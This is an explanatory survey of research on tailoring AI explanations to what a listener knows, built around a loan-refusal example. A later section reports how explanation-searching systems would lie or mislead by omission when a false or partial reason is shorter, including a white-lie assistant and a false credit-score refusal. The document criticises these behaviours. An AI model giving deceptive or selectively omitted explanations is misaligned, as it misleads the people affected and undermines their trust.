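With γ at 1 this is the ordinary search, and with γ at 0 the program counts only the shorter branch. In the loan example, asking about R leads to one statement if she says yes and two if she says no. The ordinary search scores this as 3 statements, which is worse than making 2 without asking. With γ at 0.4, the value the researchers used in their tests, the score is 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8, so the program would ask if the question added nothing to the score.

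The discount makes the program more likely to risk a longer conversation for the chance of a short one, but it isn't a probability. If only one applicant in a hundred knew the rule, the score would still be 1.8, and the program would ask a question that almost never saved anything. Weighting each branch by its likelihood, as in the loan calculation, avoids this.

Searching the whole tree is slow, so the paper also describes an *anytime* version. It guesses what the listener believes about some of the uncertain facts, finds corrections that would work if the guesses are right, and then asks her whether they are. If she confirms them, it gives the explanation. Otherwise it rules out whatever conflicts with her answers and continues the search. For the loan applicant, it might assume that she knows the rule, find that F would then be enough, and ask about the rule before stating F.

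Sreedharan and colleagues compared the three methods on 15 problems about blocks, packages and rovers. These are the totals and average times from their results:

| | Conformant | Conditional | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Statements made | 56 | 49 | 41 |
| Questions and statements | 56 | 74 | 81 |
| Average time per problem | 69 seconds | 113 seconds | 17 seconds |

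The anytime figures are for the first explanation it found. It was by far the fastest method, and it asked the most questions.

Conditional explanations used 7 fewer statements than conformant explanations but required 25 questions. In seven problems, the program asked a total of 15 questions without shortening any explanation. In two of the rover problems, it used fewer statements without asking anything, which shouldn't be possible if the conformant explanation was the shortest. Excluding those two problems, 25 questions saved 5 statements, so a question would have to be at most a fifth as burdensome as a statement to be worth asking. The stored listener apparently lacked most of the facts the program asked about, so there was little to leave out.

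No people took part. The program looked up each answer in the simulated listener's model, so the answers were instant and always correct. The number of questions also tends to grow with the number of uncertain beliefs, and *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* mentions this potentially large number as a drawback of the whole approach.

Another problem with the question put to the commander is that it tells her the path has collapsed. Likewise, "Did you know that we refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income?" states the rule and also makes the applicant reply, so it can't take less effort than just stating the rule. The applicant may also say yes to avoid seeming ignorant. Sreedharan and colleagues raise a separate worry, that choosing explanations based on what someone doesn't know could amount to lying by omission.

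### Learning what to ask

Planning programs ask about facts that someone has already listed. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) developed PASSING, which asks questions to gauge how much a user knows about the subject of her query and places her on a five-level scale from novice to expert.

The first test was whether a language model could tell the level from the query alone. GPT-4o judged 50 hard academic questions and 50 school science questions five times each. Agreement among the five judgements was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Asked directly, the model scored 41 on the academic questions and 31 on the school ones, and it answered "unknown" 28% and 83% of the time, respectively. Telling it to reason step by step lowered agreement to 28 on the academic questions and raised it to 70 on the school ones, but only because it now answered "unknown" for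 90% of the school questions.

These were exam questions that no real user had asked, so "unknown" was arguably the right answer. The test shows that the guesses were unstable, but it can't show how often a guess about a real person would be wrong.

PASSING learned what to ask by practising on simulated users played by GPT-4o mini. For each query, another model listed the concepts needed to understand the answer and marked how advanced each one was. Simulated novices knew only the simplest concepts, while simulated experts knew them all. Afterward, a language model identified which questions had revealed a user's level and turned them into general strategies. In a second round, the simulated users also had personalities and could refuse to answer, so that PASSING could learn to phrase questions in ways that people would answer. The two rounds produced 13 strategies for what to ask and 8 for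 how to ask it.

In Cao and Huang's example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can see fainter objects. PASSING asks whether she knows what light-gathering power means and how it differs from magnification. She says she thought a bigger aperture was mainly for zooming in. PASSING then asks how she would collect more rainwater, and she works out that a wider opening might catch more light. It rates her an "advanced beginner" and explains that doubling the aperture collects about four times as much light.

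The first question uncovered a misconception, but the final answer does not cover magnification. The rainwater question may have already corrected the misconception, in which case PASSING taught her something while assessing what she knew. An applicant refused a loan would have a similar problem if the lender asked good questions but recorded only that she was a beginner.

PASSING asked 1.2 questions on average. The table shows how often it picked the right one of the five levels:

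| Model and questions | Users played by a language model | Users played by students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, academic | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, school science | 87% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, academic | 77% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, school science | 79% | 56% |

The methods that asked nothing scored 16% to 22%, about what guessing would achieve, since the query contained no clue to the level the researchers had assigned. With simulated users, 97% of PASSING's estimates were at most one level off. It was less accurate at the top of the scale, where the GPT-4o version recognised only 1 of 14 simulated experts on academic questions.

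The people in the second column were ten graduate students in computer science and AI, who played all five levels. They had descriptions of each level, sample replies and a list of the concepts they were supposed to know. Nobody tested whether PASSING could identify what the students themselves knew. The descriptions came from the same theory of expertise that PASSING uses to classify users, which probably made the levels easier to recognise than they would be in real conversations.

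Better estimates also made surprisingly little difference to the answers. With GPT-4o and academic questions, the accuracy of the estimates rose from 16% to 77%, but the simulated users' ratings of how well they could follow the answer rose only from 3.69 to 3.83 out of 5. The students reported a much larger improvement over another method, but a graduate student pretending to be a novice can't easily judge what a novice would understand.

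### Simulated users are too helpful

Simulated users tend to know too much. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that real fifth-graders got 69% of questions right on a reading task, while six language models told to act like fifth-graders got 96% to 99%. To prevent this, PASSING lists the concepts each user doesn't know, though the model playing the user still has to follow the list.

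Simulated users also tend to be more talkative, polite and patient than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29% of real people's messages were short and about 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's when it played a customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users asked questions in 19% of their turns and real users in 10%. A system that explains first and waits for the listener to ask would therefore look better in simulation than it should. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that real people became less willing over time, but the simulated customers modelled on them didn't reproduce this. PASSING's simulated users could refuse to answer a question, but only in patterns the researchers had written.

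Real people may react to questions in ways that a simulation wouldn't include. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke one of the stated requirements. For instance, the lock had to be installed within a week, and a faulty recommendation might match someone's preference for having it installed for them but miss the deadline.

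People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. The questions were about preferences, so the effect may differ when a system asks what someone knows. But if the brother has repaid the loan and the lender's records are out of date, an applicant who has just answered careful questions about her debts might be less likely to object.

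### What people can't report about themselves

The calculation at the start assumed that the applicant's answers are correct. Suppose the system asks, "Do you know what your debts come to as a share of your income?" An applicant who has mistakenly calculated 31% will sincerely say yes. The system then leaves out the correct total, 46%, which is the one fact she needs. People can't report a misconception they don't know they have, and they often overestimate how well they understand something.

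Even a few wrong answers can cancel the benefit of asking. With q at 0.5, the plan with two questions is 0.85 better than stating both facts. But an applicant who wrongly says that she knows R hears only F and doesn't understand the refusal. If understanding is worth 10, she ends up 8.7 worse off than if she had answered correctly. Half of applicants don't know R, and the plan loses its advantage once about one in five of that half say they do. If the penalty for a statement is a more realistic 0.1, and the penalty for a question is a quarter of that, the advantage disappears when fewer than one in a hundred of them answer wrongly.

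Some questions are also impossible for the listener to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with requests to write software, contrasts two questions. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but it gives little guidance. A question about the internal state of a cache manager could be useful, but few users can answer it. A lender's equivalent of the second question is "Do you know how we treat contingent liabilities?" An applicant who knows all about her co-signed loan may say no because she doesn't recognise the term.

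### Asking her to use what she knows

A system can test what people know instead of asking them to rate their knowledge. The lender could ask the applicant, "What is the most that someone with an income of $50,000 could owe and still get a loan from us?" If she answers $20,000, she knows the 40% rule. The question doesn't reveal the rule, and unlike "Do you know the limit?", it can't be answered with a yes.

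"How did you add up your debts?" is better still. Her answer shows whether she left out the co-signed loan, counted half of it, or thinks it's her brother's debt because he makes the payments. The lender doesn't need to anticipate these mistakes.

PASSING arrived at similar questions through practice. Its strategies include asking the user to distinguish two similar concepts, apply an idea in a new situation, give an example of her own, or explain the reasoning behind a step. In *KnowSim*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) instructed one tutoring assistant to ask what the user would predict and why, and to avoid questions she could answer by looking up a fact. They warned another assistant against opening with a question when the user has nothing to reason from. A person who says she has no idea how to think about a disease should get a simple explanation first.

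These are sensible instructions, but neither project shows that such questions lead to better explanations than asking "Do you know X?" User ratings wouldn't be enough to show this. Lee and colleagues tested real people before and after they worked on maths problems with an assistant, and those who rated the conversation more highly tended to have learned slightly less (a correlation of −0.27).

A question that makes people think also takes more effort than one they can answer with a word. If one open question reveals everything the lender needs to know, the average effort is 2.4 + q, where q is the effort the question takes. Asking then reduces the total only if q is below 1.6, which is still less than the effort a statement takes. A refused applicant may also resent being quizzed by the company that turned her down, and refuse to answer. Her refusal isn't evidence of what she knows, so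 the system should then state both facts. A lender that withheld the explanation until she replied might never give it to her.

The open question is most useful after the short explanation has failed. If the applicant has read both facts and still writes that she should qualify, repeating them won't help. The easiest way for the lender to find out that she counts only half of the co-signed loan is to ask how she added up her debts.

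## Can a system explain well without modelling the listener?

A lender that can't find out what an applicant believes could send a reasonable first explanation and wait for questions, tell every applicant everything, or let applicants choose how much detail they want. Sceptics of user modelling have argued since the 1980s that methods like these are more realistic than estimating beliefs.

### Explaining first and repairing later

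Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, objected that the expert systems of their day couldn't clarify an explanation or take follow-up questions when a user didn't understand it. They thought explaining requires dialogue, so a system should be ready for its first attempt to fail.

*Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models* (Moore and Paris, 1992) argues that writing a detailed user model by hand for every user takes too long and is prone to error, and that nobody can guarantee a model is complete or correct. Human advisers manage without such a model. In a conversation Moore recorded, a student asks a teacher how to store the operators in a calculator program. When the student says only "Oh... uh... uh...", the teacher offers another way of doing it. If the teacher had known exactly what the student was missing, the fuller explanation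 would have come at the start.

Their own system advises people on improving programs written in Lisp. In the worked example, it recommends replacing SETQ, a command for storing a value, with the more general SETF. The user asks why, and the system answers that SETF can store a value in any "generalized variable", while SETQ works only with simple variables. Although nothing in its records indicates that the user knows the term "generalized variable", the system uses it and makes a note of the assumption. When the user replies "Huh?", the system checks its notes, finds the assumption and explains the term.

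The system could explain by naming a broader category, generalising from something familiar, or giving examples. It generalises from simple variables, because that explanation connects with four concepts it treats as known to the user, while the others connect with only two each. When the user says "Huh?" again, the system gives examples.

The best feature of this method is that the user never has to work out what she has failed to understand. A lender's system could state only the 46% total, note that it has assumed she knows the 40% rule, and add the rule if she writes "I don't get it".

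But the method still needs a user model. The Lisp system assumes everyone knows certain basic concepts, and it scans the user's program for commands she has already used. Without those records, it couldn't tell which terms to note as assumptions. A false record does more harm than a missing one. If the system had wrongly recorded that the user knew the term, it would have found no assumption to check after the first "Huh?" It would have tried another explanation of the whole recommendation or, if it had none, offered a menu of questions that included "What is a generalized variable?"

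Moore and Paris illustrate the method with this one dialogue and report no test with users. They cite research by Falzon and Cahour showing that human experts quickly assign the other person to a stereotype and revise it when that person's reactions don't fit. So even advisers who rely on feedback start from a rough picture of the listener.

### How little a system can know

Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, doubted that a system could learn much about its users, even with far better technology than existed at the time. She imagined a benefits system in which a clerk types in the answers of an 89-year-old disabled widow. The widow reports a pension of 17 pounds and 3 pence, and says that a priest sometimes gives her 2 pounds. The system might conclude that she is honest, since she mentions the gifts and even the pence, but she might just like to be accurate. The clerk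 writes that she should get "a pretty lavish benefit", which could mean that he resents her, but that is also a guess.

A system that acts on a weak guess can do worse than one that doesn't guess. In another of Sparck Jones's examples, a client asks a travel system whether he can get to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy trains or dislike flying. If the system assumes he is short of money, it replies that even the train costs $100. If it assumes he wants fun, it suggests the Orient Express. Either reply will seem odd to a client who had another reason, and asking for his reasons may irritate him if he has none. Sparck Jones would list the trains with their times and prices, which gives the client enough information "to apply his own model of himself".

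Her warning may matter more now that language models readily make up details about the people they write for. A lender's system that infers an applicant is anxious or bad with money has evidence as weak as the benefits system's, but it can present its guess much more fluently.

However, Sparck Jones doesn't reject user models altogether. She separates *decision properties*, the facts about a person that a system needs for its main task, from other facts about them. The system should make every effort to learn the decision properties and be very cautious about the rest. When a lender decides on a loan, the applicant's debts are a decision property and her beliefs about them are not. But Sparck Jones also notes that when a system chooses what to tell someone, other properties become decision properties for that choice. By this reasoning, a system that explains a refusal should try to find out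 what the applicant believes about her debts, but can ignore her religion and mood.

The traveller is also an easy case, because he knows what he wants and lacks only a timetable. The widow is a harder case, because she believes that her benefit depends mainly on age. Sparck Jones suggests that the system might correct this belief while explaining why it asks certain questions. It could hardly correct her if it only announced the amount.

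### The listener who asks nothing

Kass and Finin, by contrast, argue in *The need for user models in generating expert system explanations* that a system needs a model of its user to explain well, because users differ in their knowledge, goals and preferences, and these differences affect every aspect of a good explanation. They also consider user models practical to build, because a system can "eavesdrop" on its own conversation with the user instead of questioning her.

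The main weakness of explaining first and repairing later is that it relies on the listener to report a problem. An applicant who lacks a fact often notices, because she meets a word she doesn't know or can't see why the conclusion follows, but an applicant with a misconception may not. Suppose she thinks the lender counts her co-signed loan only because her brother once missed a payment. She reads that the loan counts in full and brings her debts to 46%, finds this reasonable, and doesn't write back. Six months later, after her brother has paid on time every month, she reapplies and the lender refuses her again.

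The people who judged a robot's route from an outdated map also often didn't ask about routes that should have puzzled them, though they lost points for asking. The applicant who blames her brother's missed payment has even less reason to ask.

Moore and Paris explicitly leave misconceptions out of their system. They also suggest that a system could record a concept as known if it defines the concept and the user asks nothing further, though they want studies of what people's follow-up behaviour shows. If the user has misunderstood the definition, this rule creates a false record that their repair method can't detect.

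A user model would help the applicant only if it included the possibility that she blames the missed payment. The case for modelling is therefore strongest when a false belief is common enough that a lender has seen it before, perhaps in letters of complaint.

### One full account for everyone

If a system can't tell what someone doesn't know, it could tell them everything. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used a music recommender to test how much an explanation should include. They distinguish *completeness*, how much of the system's reasoning an explanation covers, from *soundness*, how accurately it describes the parts it covers.

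The recommender first searched the listening habits of about 200,000 people for the 15 whose tastes were most like the participant's, and took artists from those 15. It then chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each song.

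The fullest version showed a sample of the real trees, all 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence and a chart of the whole process. Another version was just as complete but replaced the 100 trees with a single test of one feature. A third showed the real trees but left out the chart, the confidence and ten of the listeners. The fourth was in between in both completeness and faithfulness to the real system.

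People with the fullest version had three of the four highest scores for understanding, and most people with the in-between version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the in-between version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. People who saw accurate trees without the rest of the process also did badly. They focused much of their attention on the trees and expressed more uncertainty about how the system worked.

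The complete but simplified version produced the second-best understanding on average, and participants thought it the most worthwhile for the effort. But it also received the three lowest ratings for trust. One participant kept reading that the system had chosen songs for their loudness and couldn't see why it used nothing else. The participant was right to be suspicious, because the real system did use other features.

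Each version had only four or five participants, so these differences are suggestive at best, and Kulesza and colleagues describe the study as qualitative. Participants also sat with a researcher for up to two hours, so they gave the song recommendations far more attention than most people would.

At some point, every participant wrongly assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. This result doesn't depend on comparing such small groups. Every participant had a sheet that listed everything the system knew about a song. One read it several times and still asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account. She worked out that it probably didn't only after checking the sheet again with that question in mind. A complete list of what a system uses can correct a false belief about lyrics only if the reader thinks to check whether they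 are on it.

For a loan refusal, a full account could be quite short:

*Your own debts come to 31% of your income. You also co-signed a loan, and we count all of it, which adds 15%. That makes 46%, and our limit is 40%.*

This letter lets the applicant compare the lender's calculation with her own, which the shortest conformant explanation can't do. If she counted only half of the co-signed loan, she will see 15% where she had 7.5% and can find her mistake. If her brother has already repaid the loan, she can see which entry is out of date and tell the lender. The lender doesn't need to have anticipated either possibility. This is Sparck Jones's approach to the Istanbul trains, and it works well here.

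The letter works because the whole calculation fits into three sentences. Few people would read a letter that set out 100 decision trees. The letter also doesn't correct the applicant who blames her brother's missed payment, since it doesn't mention payments. The lender could add that it counts co-signed loans regardless of who pays them or whether they pay on time. But it could also list many other factors that made no difference, such as her age, her job or her postcode. To choose among them, it needs some idea of what applicants tend to believe.

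### Several explanations side by side

A system could also offer several kinds of explanation and let each person use whichever they find clearest. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) examines three kinds that researchers commonly produce for language models. *Highlight explanations* mark the parts of the input that mattered most. *Natural language explanations* give the reasons in ordinary sentences. *Chain-of-thought reasoning* is the steps a model writes out before its answer.

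Each form of explanation has weaknesses. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, and the highlights might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Highlighting single words can't show that "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. Similarly, highlighting "46%" and "40%" in a loan file would leave the applicant to work out that one is her total and the other is the limit. Ordinary sentences can state the connection, but they can also be readable and persuasive while misdescribing how the model reached its decision. Sun concludes that no single form is enough for every task.

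These are good reasons to develop more than one form, but they don't show that a reader understands more when she gets several together. She has more to read, and the forms may conflict or all leave out the same thing. Reading the refusal in three forms won't help an applicant who believes her brother's payments make a difference if none of the forms explains that the payments don't.

Offering different content would help more. Moore and Paris describe an interface, built by Moore and Swartout, that lets a user select any part of an explanation and see a menu of questions about it. An applicant could select "co-signed loan" and find "Why does all of it count?" and "Does it matter who makes the payments?" She wouldn't have to put her confusion into words. Even an applicant who isn't confused might see the question about payments and realise that she had assumed an answer. But the menu would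 include that question only if someone at the lender had already guessed that an applicant might make that assumption.

### Letting the user set the level

With a complexity slider, a system doesn't have to guess how expert someone is, and people can adjust the explanation as their needs change. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, point out that a professor may sometimes want a simple definition of a term in her own field. A system that relied on a user model, and had correctly classed her as an expert, would give her a definition that was too technical.

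Sixteen people, mostly with academic and scientific backgrounds, used a chatbot with a five-level slider and an ordinary chatbot to explore scientific topics they knew little about. Thirteen liked the flexibility of the slider. With the ordinary chatbot, seven typed in the level they wanted, four of them before they had seen the slider. This is good evidence that people want such control, at least when they are exploring a subject. But ten participants thought the levels should differ more, and six of them identified pairs of neighbouring levels that felt much the same.

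Panigrahi and August tested whether language models can write at five distinct levels. They had several models answer 98 scientific questions for audiences ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar ones, information as the number of separate facts, and length in characters. All three should rise with each level.

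Answers usually got longer from each level to the next. DeepSeek-V3.1's did so at every step for 99% of the questions. Jargon increased less consistently. Even with the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose at every step for only 46% of the questions, and the number of facts did so for 33%. Five answers in random order would show an increase at every step less than 1% of the time, so the models were clearly adjusting their answers. They had the most difficulty near the top of the scale. Between the fourth and fifth levels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the jargon for only 55% of the questions, barely better than chance.

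Sometimes a longer answer was simpler because the model used the extra length to spell out something it had already mentioned. A user who moves the slider up to learn more may therefore get a longer answer with fewer facts. Results were similar with a larger set of 459 questions and with audiences that differed more. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may separate the levels better.

Even with better separation, the slider wouldn't be suitable for explaining a refusal. The 40% rule isn't more advanced than the 46% total, so a complexity setting can't indicate that an applicant knows one but not the other. A simple version might say only that the applicant owes too much, and an expert version might mention "contingent liabilities" without giving the total. A lender that offers a slider should include both facts at every level and use the slider to change only the wording and background.

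### Learning what removes surprise

A system can also learn from earlier listeners which statements stop them from finding its behaviour strange, without describing what they believe. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* takes this approach.

The main example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute. Now and then it makes a detour to a station where it can recharge its battery and where an inspector checks fragile boxes. A new employee who sees the detour may not know that fragile boxes need checking, or may not realise that this box is fragile. To find out what helps, the system shows people some of the robot's steps along with different sets of statements, and asks whether each step makes sense. It uses their answers to predict how a new person would react, and then picks the set of statements with the lowest total:

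cost of the statements + α × number of steps that would still seem strange

The setting α determines how many statements it is worth making to remove one puzzling step.

The researchers recruited 45 people online and taught them the same basic facts about the warehouse. Each person watched eight of the robot's trips and received another statement after each of the first seven. The researchers dropped seven people who had found nothing strange on the first trip, and used the answers of the other 38 to train a simple classifier, which predicted people's judgements with 93.5% accuracy. According to the classifier, the single statement "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" was enough to explain the detour, presumably because people who read it inferred that the box was fragile. A method that compares the listener's beliefs with the robot's would have told them both the inspection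 rule and that the box was fragile.

The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often people found a step strange. If most steps looked normal, a program that always predicted "makes sense" would also score well. The researchers also didn't test whether the chosen explanation worked for new people.

A lender could use the same idea by sending test letters to people it has refused and asking whether the refusal makes sense to them. The share who say yes would be an estimate of each letter's robustness, and the lender wouldn't have to list anybody's beliefs. The answers could also reveal that a letter has a problem no list had included, though not what the problem is. For example, a letter that says the co-signed loan "counts" might puzzle applicants who count only half of it.

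Surprise is a poor measure of misunderstanding. The applicant who blames her brother's missed payment would say that the refusal makes sense, and so would an applicant who had expected to be refused because of her age. The lender would count both letters as successes. In the warehouse study, the seven people who found nothing strange may have understood the robot, or they may have held a mistaken belief that made the detour look normal. Dropping them was reasonable, but a method based on surprise can't help them.

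The method doesn't require the statements to be true, either. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* acknowledges a "troubling" similarity between producing useful explanations and producing lies. If a false reason satisfied more applicants than the real one, the formula would score it higher. A lender has to restrict the system to true statements before the system starts learning.

The method assumes that new listeners resemble earlier ones, so the researchers suggest grouping people into types, learning separate predictions for each type, and inferring a new person's type from their reactions. That would bring back a user model, in the form of stereotypes learned from data.

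### The guesses that remain

None of these methods stores a detailed picture of the individual applicant's beliefs, but each works only if certain things are true of her:

| Method | What has to be true of the applicant | Someone it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explain, then repair | She notices that she hasn't understood, and writes back | She accepts the refusal for the wrong reason |
| One full account | She reads all of it and compares it with her own reasoning | She thinks something mattered that the letter doesn't mention |
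| Several explanations | At least one of them contains what she lacks | She holds a false belief that none of them addresses |
| Level set by the user | She can tell which level she needs, and it contains what she lacks | She is an expert who doesn't know this lender's policy |
| Learning from surprise | She thinks like earlier applicants, and misunderstanding would surprise her | She expected a refusal, but for another reason |

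These assumptions are user models in the weak sense that a compiler has one. They are harder to notice than a stored probability of 0.5, and no reply from the applicant will change them. But most of them are about applicants in general, so a lender can check them by testing its letters.

The lender doesn't need a model of each applicant to explain a decision as simple as the loan refusal. It can send everyone the three-sentence calculation and make it easy to reply. To find the misconceptions that nobody complains about, it can ask a sample of refused applicants to explain the refusal in their own words, rather than asking whether it makes sense. If many of them mistakenly mention missed payments, the lender should add a sentence to the letter to correct that misconception.

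## Does a listener's agreement show that the explanation worked?

The lender's system tells the refused applicant that her debts come to 46% of her income. It leaves out the 40% rule because it estimated from her earlier message an 84.5% probability that she knows the rule. She writes back, "OK, that makes sense." The system still can't see her beliefs, so her reply is only evidence of whether she understands. Suppose 90% of applicants who understand the refusal would write this, and so would 60% of those who don't, because they are polite, tired or want the conversation to end. By Bayes' rule, her agreement raises the probability that she understands only slightly, from 84.5% to 89.1%.

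### What a minimal correction leaves behind

A listener can sincerely say "that makes sense" and still hold a false belief. In model reconciliation, a program that looks for the smallest correction stops as soon as the decision makes sense to the listener, so it may leave other false beliefs uncorrected.

Suppose the applicant earns $50,000 and thinks the lender's limit on debt is 45% of income. She reads that her debts come to 46%, or $23,000, and accepts the refusal. Then she pays off $1,000, bringing them down to 44%, and applies again. The lender refuses her a second time, because the limit is actually 40% and she needed to pay off $3,000. The explanation relied on her false belief about the limit, which happened to lead to the right conclusion. If she had thought the limit was 50%, she would have objected, and the lender could have corrected her.

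A true explanation can also lead a listener who holds one false belief to form another. An applicant who co-signed her brother's loan may think that lenders count such a loan only when the borrower has stopped paying. When she reads that it counts in full, she accepts the lender's refusal and wrongly concludes that her brother has stopped paying.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) contains a small logical example in which the same thing happens. The explainer holds seven statements and the listener four. The smallest correction gives her three of the seven and removes one of her own beliefs, and she then accepts the decision. But one of those three statements, together with two beliefs she already had, now implies that another of the explainer's statements is false. Before the explanation, her beliefs did not settle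 whether that statement was true.

### Does leaving things out amount to lying?

In their 2018 paper about the rescue robot, Sreedharan and colleagues write that one could see the robot's questions to the commander as "lying by omission", because the robot uses her lack of knowledge to shorten its explanation. Once she confirms that she knows about the collapsed path, it explains nothing more. If she also thinks the robot can use its hands, as the commander in their main example does, she will keep thinking so and may later order it to clear rubble.

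They reply, correctly, that people also select what to include, but people may not select the way the program does. In the study where people explained routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map, most marked only the relevant changes when they had to be brief, and every change otherwise. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant changes even when they didn't have to be brief.

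The maps contained few changes, so marking them all took little effort, and people might be more selective with a longer list. But the result suggests that people shorten an explanation when saying more takes more effort, and not simply because the listener would already accept the decision. The comparison with human explainers therefore supports brevity more strongly for a spoken warning than for a letter.

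A more useful test of an omission is whether the missing fact would change what the listener does next. Nobody who asks why Challenger exploded would act differently after hearing that the atmosphere contains oxygen. But a commander who learns that the robot can't use its hands won't order it to clear rubble, and an applicant who learns that the limit is 40% will pay off $3,000 instead of $1,000. If the lender suspects she has the limit wrong but omits it because she will accept the refusal anyway, the lender misleads her, even though every sentence in its letter is true.

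### False reasons that satisfy everyone

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) considers what could happen if model reconciliation allowed false corrections. In its scenario, a rescuer takes a roundabout route through a damaged building because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. The rescuer would have to tell a teammate about all of the rubble to explain this truthfully, but could give a quicker, false explanation that a single door is blocked.

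Allowing a program to use false statements can never make its shortest explanation longer, because it can still use true ones. A program that aims only for a short explanation the listener will accept will therefore lie whenever a lie is shorter. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, point out that a system can do this without malicious intent, even while cooperating with someone. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get them to eat healthily.

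In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues note that a program has many more possible corrections to search through when looking for a lie than when looking for a true explanation, so telling the truth may take less computation. This difference gives loan applicants little protection, because the lender's staff could write the lie themselves.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people what they thought of the rescuer's lie. Some imagined telling it to a human teammate, some judged a robot that told it to a human, and some imagined telling it to a robot. About 60% of the last group approved. When participants heard that the teammate would probably find out, approval fell except among those who imagined lying to a robot. The wording may have encouraged approval, since it presented the lie as achieving the explanation's purpose "more effectively". Even if it didn't,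 approval that depends on the listener not finding out is a poor reason to let a system lie to her.

People were more comfortable when the explanation was true but hadn't been part of the rescuer's reasoning. It said that the left and right sides of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map, and only 15% of those with a human teammate objected. Their comfort seems reasonable here because the explanation follows from the real reason. It would seem less reasonable if a lender explained a refusal with a fact about the applicant that was true but irrelevant to the decision.

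The researchers compare the lie with a doctor's decision to hide bad news from a patient. Ancient Greek advice to physicians was to conceal most things, but support for this has fallen among both doctors and patients. Doctors who hide bad news usually want the patient to recover, whereas a lender may share no such aim with someone it has refused.

A dishonest lender doesn't need to know what the applicant believes either. Suppose again that understanding is worth 10 points and each statement subtracts 2. A true letter must state both the 40% rule and the 46% total to work for all three possible applicants, so it scores 6. If the lender instead writes, falsely, that the applicant's credit score is below its minimum, an applicant who doesn't know her score can't dispute it. That one sentence makes the refusal understandable to all three applicants and scores 8. A search for the shortest explanation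 that satisfies every possible listener would choose the lie unless its designers had restricted it to true statements. A reason may therefore not be the real one even if every applicant agrees with it.

### When the system has the facts wrong

A rule against lying doesn't help when the system's own information is wrong. In their paper on probabilistic explanations, Vasileiou and colleagues list a correct system model as a standard assumption of model reconciliation. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in a footnote to their 2018 paper that the robot's model can be wrong, and suggest refining it through interaction with people.

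If the applicant's brother has repaid the co-signed loan but the lender's records don't show it, her agreement with the explanation is a bad sign. She may have given up, or assumed that the lender knows something she doesn't.

In the paper with the seven statements, Vasileiou and colleagues propose DR-Arg, originally called DR-HAI, a method that lets the listener argue back. The listener asks about the decision, and the system gives its reasons. She can then question a reason or refute it with a counterargument, which the system can refute in turn. The dialogue ends when she has no questions or objections left and says that she understands, which doesn't necessarily mean that she agrees.

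The researchers prove that every dialogue ends and that every completed dialogue succeeds. Success means only that the decision would follow if the listener added the system's reasons to her beliefs and dropped whatever conflicted with them. The method assumes she is willing to do this, because it treats her beliefs only as her picture of what the system knows.

DR-Arg also lets the listener object without letting her correct the system. In the logical example, the system has no counterargument to her last objection and acknowledges it, but the update afterwards deletes the belief behind the objection and keeps the system's statement. If an applicant wrote that her brother had repaid the loan, the update could delete that belief too, and the lender would keep the wrong figure and count the explanation as a success.

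*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* describes a conversation that can change the robot's model as well as the person's. It begins when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect, so she doesn't have to speak up to start it. Similarly, if a refused loan applicant reapplies immediately without reporting any change in her debts, the lender has reason to suspect that one of them has the facts wrong, and it could ask her to check its figures.

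### Felt and tested understanding

People who say they understand are reporting a feeling. To test their understanding, a researcher has to give them a task they could get wrong.

The study that asked people with an outdated map whether a robot's route was the shortest included such a test. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. Some explanations showed only that the robot could follow the route, not that it was the shortest. Anyone who just trusted the robot would have called those routes the shortest too, but most of the people who had asked for an explanation judged both kinds of route correctly. This is good evidence that they understood what the explanations showed, though they could have answered correctly with other mistakes still on their maps.

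Most participants also said that the explanations were helpful and that they trusted the robot more, but these were only ratings. Participants' requests for explanations were a poor guide to whether they needed them. They didn't ask about some puzzling routes, and they asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues think the scoring may have made participants cautious.

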